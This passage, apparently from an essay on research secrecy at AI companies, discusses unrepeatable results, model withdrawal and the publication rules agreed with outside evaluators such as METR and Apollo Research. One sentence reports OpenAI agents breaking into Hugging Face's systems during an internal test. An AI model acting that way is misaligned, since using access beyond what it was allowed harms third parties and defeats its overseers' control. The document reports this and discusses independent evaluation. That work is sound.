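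As one commenter on Hacker News argued, academics also hold back important work to keep their lead. But they normally do so only until a paper is ready, because they need the publication for their careers, while a company can hold a result back indefinitely.

### Results that outsiders can check but not repeat

Secrecy does less harm to theorems than to any other kind of result, because readers can check a proof without trusting the company. Anyone can put the two points from the Jacobian counterexample into the formula for Levent Alpöge's map and see that both give $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, and a computer can check Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

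Outsiders cannot repeat the search. A correct proof does not show how many attempts failed, what the computing cost was, or how much a human steered the model. A mathematician who wants to use the theorem hardly needs those facts, but they matter a great deal to anyone studying how AI systems do mathematics, a basic question about AI, who has to rely on whatever the company chooses to describe. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, adds that the advantage lies in the tools and the computing budget as well as the models, and that often only a few people inside the developing company have all three.

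Experimental claims about unreleased models are much harder to check than proofs, which readers can verify from the text. If a company announces that an internal model cheats less often after a new kind of training, an outsider would need the model, the training method or at least records of the model's behaviour to check the claim.

Even a model that the public can use may soon be withdrawn. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, an early programming model on which academics had based many studies, and kept it available to researchers only after they complained. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, so academics do better to use a weaker open-weight model than a stronger proprietary one for experiments that others should be able to repeat in five years.

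### What outside evaluators may publish

When outsiders cannot repeat research, the next best option is to let a few independent evaluators examine it. Laboratories used to give evaluators a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out the main weakness of that arrangement, which is that the check can come too late. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and the behaviour had arisen long before any final check would have taken place. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

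In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised much the same within days. The principles for assessors that it published that month also gave it time to fix problems before the findings came out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such delays are normal in computer security, where researchers give a software company some weeks to fix a flaw before publishing it.

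In the negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. The ideas under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

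*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed Reuters' account. Anthropic said the evaluators it already knew decided their own methods, findings and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms until they had learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October, so the companies may have softened their positions before the story appeared.

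The agreements that followed give a clearer idea of the rules now in force.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, similar to employees | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company can do | Redact non-public information | Ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
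| What the evaluator can do | Say that the company made redactions and whether findings depend on them | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it cannot publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work as an essential condition. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

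*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first large report under the new access rules, estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's researchers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

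The public still learned something from this access that it would not otherwise have known. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3.

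Companies do allow some criticism of their work to be published. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report that rated the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research as very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that judgement, though METR's review drew partly on material Anthropic had shared in confidence. So far the evidence suggests that evaluators can publish an unfavourable verdict but often can't publish the reasons for it.

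That is a serious limit for science, where other people should be able to weigh the evidence and disagree. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reports only that a laboratory is safe, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was careful or lenient, and a company could hire the most lenient one.

OpenAI's programme drew sharper complaints. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought it fell far short of what Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz notes that Altman had pledged access equal to an employee's, whereas the assessors get access to particular models, records and staff for particular questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week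 project. Goodfire, the fourth group, will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its work.

All of these evaluators study safety. No comparable scheme lets university researchers into a company's laboratory to test its explanation of why a new architecture works, or to rerun a training experiment with one thing changed. On such questions, outsiders still depend on what companies choose to publish and the models they can download.
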